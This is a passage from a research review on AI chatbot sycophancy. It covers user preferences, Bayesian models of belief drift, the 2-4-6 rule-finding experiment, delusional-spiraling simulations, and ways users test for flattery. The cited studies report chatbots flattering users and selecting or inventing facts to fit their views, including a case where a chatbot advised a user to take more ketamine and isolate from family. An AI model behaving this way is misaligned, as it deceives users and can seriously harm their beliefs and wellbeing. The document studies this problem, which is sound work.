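Users seem to like an assistant more as it becomes more agreeable, up to about the level of today's defaults. Beyond that, more agreement seems to add nothing or begin to annoy them. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to the level of validation users like best. They sent the opening messages from their study to 54 other models and found that their default chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average one. Every model raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it. Models released since 2024 showed no clear trend toward more sycophancy.

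This is what one would expect if developers had tuned their models on user approval. If a model already has the level of sycophancy that users rate highest, making it more or less sycophantic will lower its ratings. Developers who follow the ratings would then have little reason to change it in either direction.

Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may have stronger effects when someone's identity or self-esteem is at stake. People have more reason to be hurt when they hear that they behaved badly toward a friend than when they hear that they should invest a little less in shares.

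Agreement also usually comes with a warmer tone, which makes its effect harder to isolate. Naveed and Fain's accuracy-first version had instructions to correct users directly, skip unnecessary praise and be brief, any of which might have lowered its approval even when it agreed. They acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of tone and agreement. Cheng and colleagues varied tone separately in one of their experiments on imagined conflicts. A friendlier style made no difference to whether people thought they were in the right, and little difference to how they rated the assistant.

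Warmth may even reverse the effect of agreement on trust. Conlon and Schwardmann describe an experiment by Sun and Wang on attitudes to self-driving cars, in which agreement without flattery increased people's trust in the AI. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, cite the same work as finding that sycophancy reduced trust when the chatbot was also very friendly, because people thought it insincere.

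Researchers also disagree about what sycophancy is. Some count only agreement with false statements, while others include any failure to question how a user describes a situation. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) defines it as active affirmation. The paper compares a sycophantic assistant with a neutral one that presents several perspectives, and two of its studies add one that challenges the user. Researchers can compare all three to tell whether people are drawn to agreement or put off by opposition.

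### Inferred quality or pleasure

None of these experiments shows whether users trust an agreeable assistant because they infer it is accurate or because they enjoy its agreement. The same problem arises with news readers. Cheng and colleagues come closest to measuring inferred quality, since their scale for trust in an assistant's ability covers whether it is dependable, capable, consistent and meticulous. However, trust in the assistant's integrity, which covers qualities such as goodwill and being considerate, rose about as much as trust in its ability. Participants who felt better about the conversation may simply have given higher marks for everything.

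Rathje and colleagues have evidence for both explanations. They attribute people's enjoyment of sycophantic chatbots to validation, which supports the pleasure explanation. But participants also thought the sycophantic chatbots were unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang's model predicts this even for people who want only the truth, if they are certain that they themselves are unbiased.

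One participant in *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) inferred a chatbot's reliability from their own view of a problem. The chatbot had blamed the problem on overfitting, which happens when a statistical model learns its training data too closely to work well on new data. The participant still doubted that overfitting was the cause, so they rated the chatbot low on reliability.

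Conlon and Schwardmann's participants behaved as though they wanted information. They asked for the chatbot more often on tasks that were complex or had a correct answer, and less often on moral tasks, where they might have welcomed validation more.

A better test could adapt Thaler's experiment on political news. Researchers would ask the assistant about matters on which people have firm expectations but no preferences, such as which of two cities is further north, and pay participants for estimating how likely its answer is to be correct. If agreement with their expectations raised those estimates as it does in politics, the more likely cause would be that people infer accuracy from agreement. Pleasure in being agreed with would be the more likely cause if agreement raised the estimates only on subjects people care about. The assistant's tone would have to stay the same throughout.

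### Mistaking agreement for evidence

Agreement can mislead users who take it as evidence, whatever their reason for liking it. Suppose a user gives R a probability of 0.65 and asks an assistant about it three times, believing that each answer rests on new evidence that is right 70 percent of the time. If the assistant agrees every time, her probability rises to 0.81, then 0.91, then 0.96. But if the assistant would have agreed whatever the facts, its answers gave her no evidence about R, and her probability should have stayed at 0.65.

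Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, analyse a more subtle version, in which the assistant offers evidence as well as agreement. The user has a probability p(h) for each hypothesis h. She picks one, h*, with a probability equal to her belief in it, and mentions it to the assistant. An honest assistant would reply with data from the real world. The sycophantic one replies with data of the kind she would see if h* were true. She does not know this, so she applies Bayes' rule to the data d as usual:

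p(h | d) = p(d | h) p(h) / p(d).

Her average belief after she asks depends on how often each piece of data turns up. She picks h* with probability p(h*), and the assistant then produces d with probability p(d | h*), so the overall probability of d is the sum of p(d | h*) p(h*) over all hypotheses. This sum equals p(d), the denominator in Bayes' rule, so the two cancel. This leaves the sum of p(d | h) p(h) over all possible data, which is p(h), so her average belief is the same as before she asked.

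In the running example, she says R with probability 0.65 and L with probability 0.35. The assistant replies with r 70 percent of the time if she said R and 30 percent if she said L, so the overall probability of r is 0.56. Her belief in R rises to 0.81 after r and falls to 0.44 after l, as it would with a source she trusted, and it averages 0.65 whether R or L is true. With an honest assistant, the average would be 0.70 if R were true and 0.55 if L were true.

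Individual users' beliefs change even though the average belief stays the same. Each reply makes a user more likely to state the opinion it supports, which brings more replies of the same kind. If the conversation goes on long enough, she becomes certain of R with probability 0.65 and of L with probability 0.35, regardless of which is true. These are the probabilities she first assigned to R and L, so a large group of such users would split in those proportions between people certain of R and people certain of L.

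Average belief stays the same only if users sometimes mention the answer they think less likely. If a user always mentions the likelier answer, R, their belief moves to 0.70 on average after one reply, even if L is true.

### An experiment with number sequences

To test the model, Batista and Griffiths adapted a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. They showed 557 people the sequence 2-4-6 and asked them to work out the rule behind it, which was that all three numbers must be even. Most people first think of a narrower rule, such as numbers that increase by two. Over three rounds, participants guessed the rule, said how confident they were, and then received another sequence from a chatbot based on GPT-5.1.

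Every sequence the experimenters specified obeyed the true rule, but the experimenters varied how the chatbot chose which sequence to show. If someone had guessed "increases by two", a confirming chatbot might show 8-10-12, while a disconfirming one might show 2-8-14.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
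| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instruction (default) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who used the default chatbot found the rule about a fifth as often as people who saw random sequences, and they grew more confident even though nearly all of them were wrong. Random sequences worked better than deliberate contradiction, perhaps because a contradicting sequence such as 2-8-14 rules out one narrow guess but suggests another, that the numbers rise in equal steps.

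The experiment supports the prediction about confidence more clearly than it shows that the default chatbot was sycophantic. After 2-4-6, a language model might well continue with 8-10-12 even if it had never seen the user's guess, because that is the obvious continuation. Batista and Griffiths mention this tendency as one possible cause. A fifth chatbot was told to praise participants enthusiastically but was not told how to choose sequences. Its users did no worse than the default chatbot's users, and 11.8 percent of them found the rule. The narrow selection of evidence kept people from finding it, and flattery does not seem to have made that selection narrower.

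The default chatbots in the two studies had opposite effects, possibly because the tasks differed. In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, people could learn from the chatbot about things they had overlooked, such as how tiring a repetitive job would become. In the number puzzle, a chatbot could help only by offering a sequence that the participant did not expect.

### When the user suspects sycophancy

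Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulate longer conversations to explain why some people have come to hold wildly false beliefs after weeks of talking to a chatbot. They mention Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut off contact with his family.

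In the simulations, a question has a true and a false answer, and the user initially gives each a probability of 0.5. In each of 100 rounds, she states one answer as her opinion, choosing it with a probability equal to her current belief in it. The chatbot then looks at two new facts, each of which has a 60 percent chance of supporting the true answer. An impartial chatbot reports one of them at random, while a sycophantic one makes whichever claim best supports the opinion she just stated, inventing it if necessary. The researchers vary the sycophancy rate, the share of rounds in which the chatbot is sycophantic, and count how often the user becomes at least 99 percent sure of the false answer.

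A user who thinks the chatbot is impartial multiplies her odds on an answer by 1.5 for each report that supports it, so she becomes 99 percent sure of the false answer after hearing twelve more reports for it than for the true one. With an impartial chatbot, this happens by chance less than 1 percent of the time. It happens more often as the sycophancy rate rises, and clearly so by 10 percent. When every reply is sycophantic, half of all users end up sure of the false answer, because the facts no longer influence the replies.

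Chandra and colleagues then try two remedies. The first is a chatbot that can choose which fact to report but cannot invent one. This helps, but even with only two facts to choose from, at least one supports the false answer 64 percent of the time. A user who leans the wrong way therefore still hears facts that are true but mostly misleading. Newspapers also slant by selecting facts, but they do not select them for each reader after hearing her opinion.

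The second remedy is to warn the user by telling her exactly how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies, though not how often it is sycophantic. She then estimates the sycophancy rate and the answer together. The share of users who become sure of the false answer drops below 2 percent at every sycophancy rate. It is highest at moderate rates and falls once the rate reaches about 60 percent, because heavy sycophancy is easy to spot. If the chatbot cannot invent facts, however, the share keeps rising with the sycophancy rate, probably because selective truths are harder to detect than invented facts.

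Bayes' rule keeps the danger small for a perfectly rational user who has been warned that the chatbot may be sycophantic, though the paper's title suggests that even a perfectly rational user is in danger. If she is right about how the chatbot might behave, then when she first becomes 99 percent sure of an answer, she will be wrong only one time in a hundred. Since she began with even odds, her chance of ever becoming that sure of the false answer is at most 1 in 99, averaged over the sycophancy rates she considered possible. Sycophancy can raise this chance somewhat at one rate, but the chance must then be lower at another. Chandra and colleagues reply that even a very small increase would affect many people when a chatbot has a billion users.

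The greater harm to a warned user is that she learns less. When the chatbot is very sycophantic, she comes to recognise this and ignores most of what it tells her, so her belief stays near 0.5 instead of spiralling as an unsuspecting user's does.

Real people who become suspicious may fail to do the calculation. According to Chandra and colleagues, Torres and Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a great mathematical discovery, both came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but kept spiralling.

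### Discounting a slant that users know about

Readers in Gentzkow and Shapiro's 2006 model know how much a normal source slants and discount its reports accordingly. This makes them better protected than the simulated users in Batista and Griffiths's model, who do not discount what they are told, and the warned users in Chandra and colleagues' model, who have to learn the slant as they go.

The running example shows how much this knowledge matters. Suppose again that half of an assistant's users have a prior of 0.65 and half have a prior of 0.35, a distance of 0.30, and that the assistant slants its answer toward each user's own view by σ. The table gives the average distance between the two groups' beliefs after one answer.

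| Slant σ | If users take the answer at face value | If users know the slant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.30 |

If users take answers at face value, the distance between their beliefs is 0.256 + 0.369σ, where σ is the share of unwelcome findings the assistant suppresses. The assistant therefore brings their beliefs closer together only when it suppresses less than about 12 percent of those findings. If users know the slant, any assistant whose answers are informative brings their beliefs closer together, and one that always agrees leaves their beliefs unchanged.

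Conlon and Schwardmann's results could fit either column of the table. Their default chatbot narrowed the gap, perhaps because it withheld little or because people allowed for its politeness. The more sycophantic version left the gap unchanged, as in the bottom right of the table, but the same would have happened if users had taken a slant of 0.12 at face value.

People's confidence helps distinguish between these explanations. If users had correctly discounted the more sycophantic chatbot, they would have learned less from it than from the default, and so should have been less certain of their choices. Instead, it raised their certainty more than the default did but seems to have reduced their errors less, so they apparently didn't allow for all of its slant. Participants who named sycophancy or flattery as a drawback of AI responded to the default chatbot much as everyone else did.

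Cheng and colleagues found a similar pattern in their second experiment on imagined conflicts, in which they told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI system. People trusted the same reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but its verdict affected their view of the conflict just as much. In a reputation model, by contrast, news from a less trusted source should change beliefs less.

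Rathje and colleagues' results on politics match the left-hand column's prediction for large slants. Brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effects. Rathje and colleagues attribute the changes in attitudes to one-sided facts, and Conlon and Schwardmann likewise found that the balance of arguments predicted people's choices better than flattery did. Conlon and Schwardmann report that standard models had no effect on attitudes in Rathje and colleagues' experiments, so the evidence that talking with an AI makes political opinions more extreme comes from chatbots that researchers had made unusually agreeable.

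### Whether users notice

People can discount sycophancy only if they notice it, and they often do not. Bo and colleagues found that novices who used chatbots with different levels of sycophancy on a technical problem were largely unaware of its effect on the chatbots' helpfulness and reliability. They attributed differences between the chatbots to the task or to the wording of their questions. But when the researchers asked about chatbots outside the experiment, at least a dozen participants described ones that contradicted themselves to keep agreeing. People may recognise the general problem more easily than a particular instance of it.

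In a study by Cheng and colleagues, participants talked to a chatbot about their own conflicts. Those whose chatbot always sided with them described it as "objective" and "fair", and were about as likely to mention objectivity as those whose chatbot criticised them. A user who already thinks she behaved well will not find it suspicious when a chatbot agrees.

More experienced users have found ways to test chatbots for sycophancy. Noshin and colleagues studied posts and comments on the subject from the second half of 2025 in a Reddit forum for ChatGPT users. Some people described giving the chatbot business ideas they knew were weak, to see whether it would object. Others compared its answers with those of rival assistants, or presented their own work as somebody else's. Because these people chose to write about sycophancy, their posts are weak evidence of how many users notice it, but their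 methods are sound. A user who submits a deliberately bad idea already knows how the chatbot should respond, and so gets feedback that is missing from an ordinary conversation.

Users can also test an assistant by asking it the same question in two separate conversations and claiming opposite views. An assistant that always agrees will contradict itself on the first question. One with a slant of 0.20 in each direction, as in the running example, will contradict itself on about one question in five, so asking ten questions this way would expose it 89 percent of the time. The test is imperfect because assistants sometimes vary their answers for reasons unrelated to the user, and an assistant that remembers earlier conversations may respond to the user's real views instead of the claimed ones.
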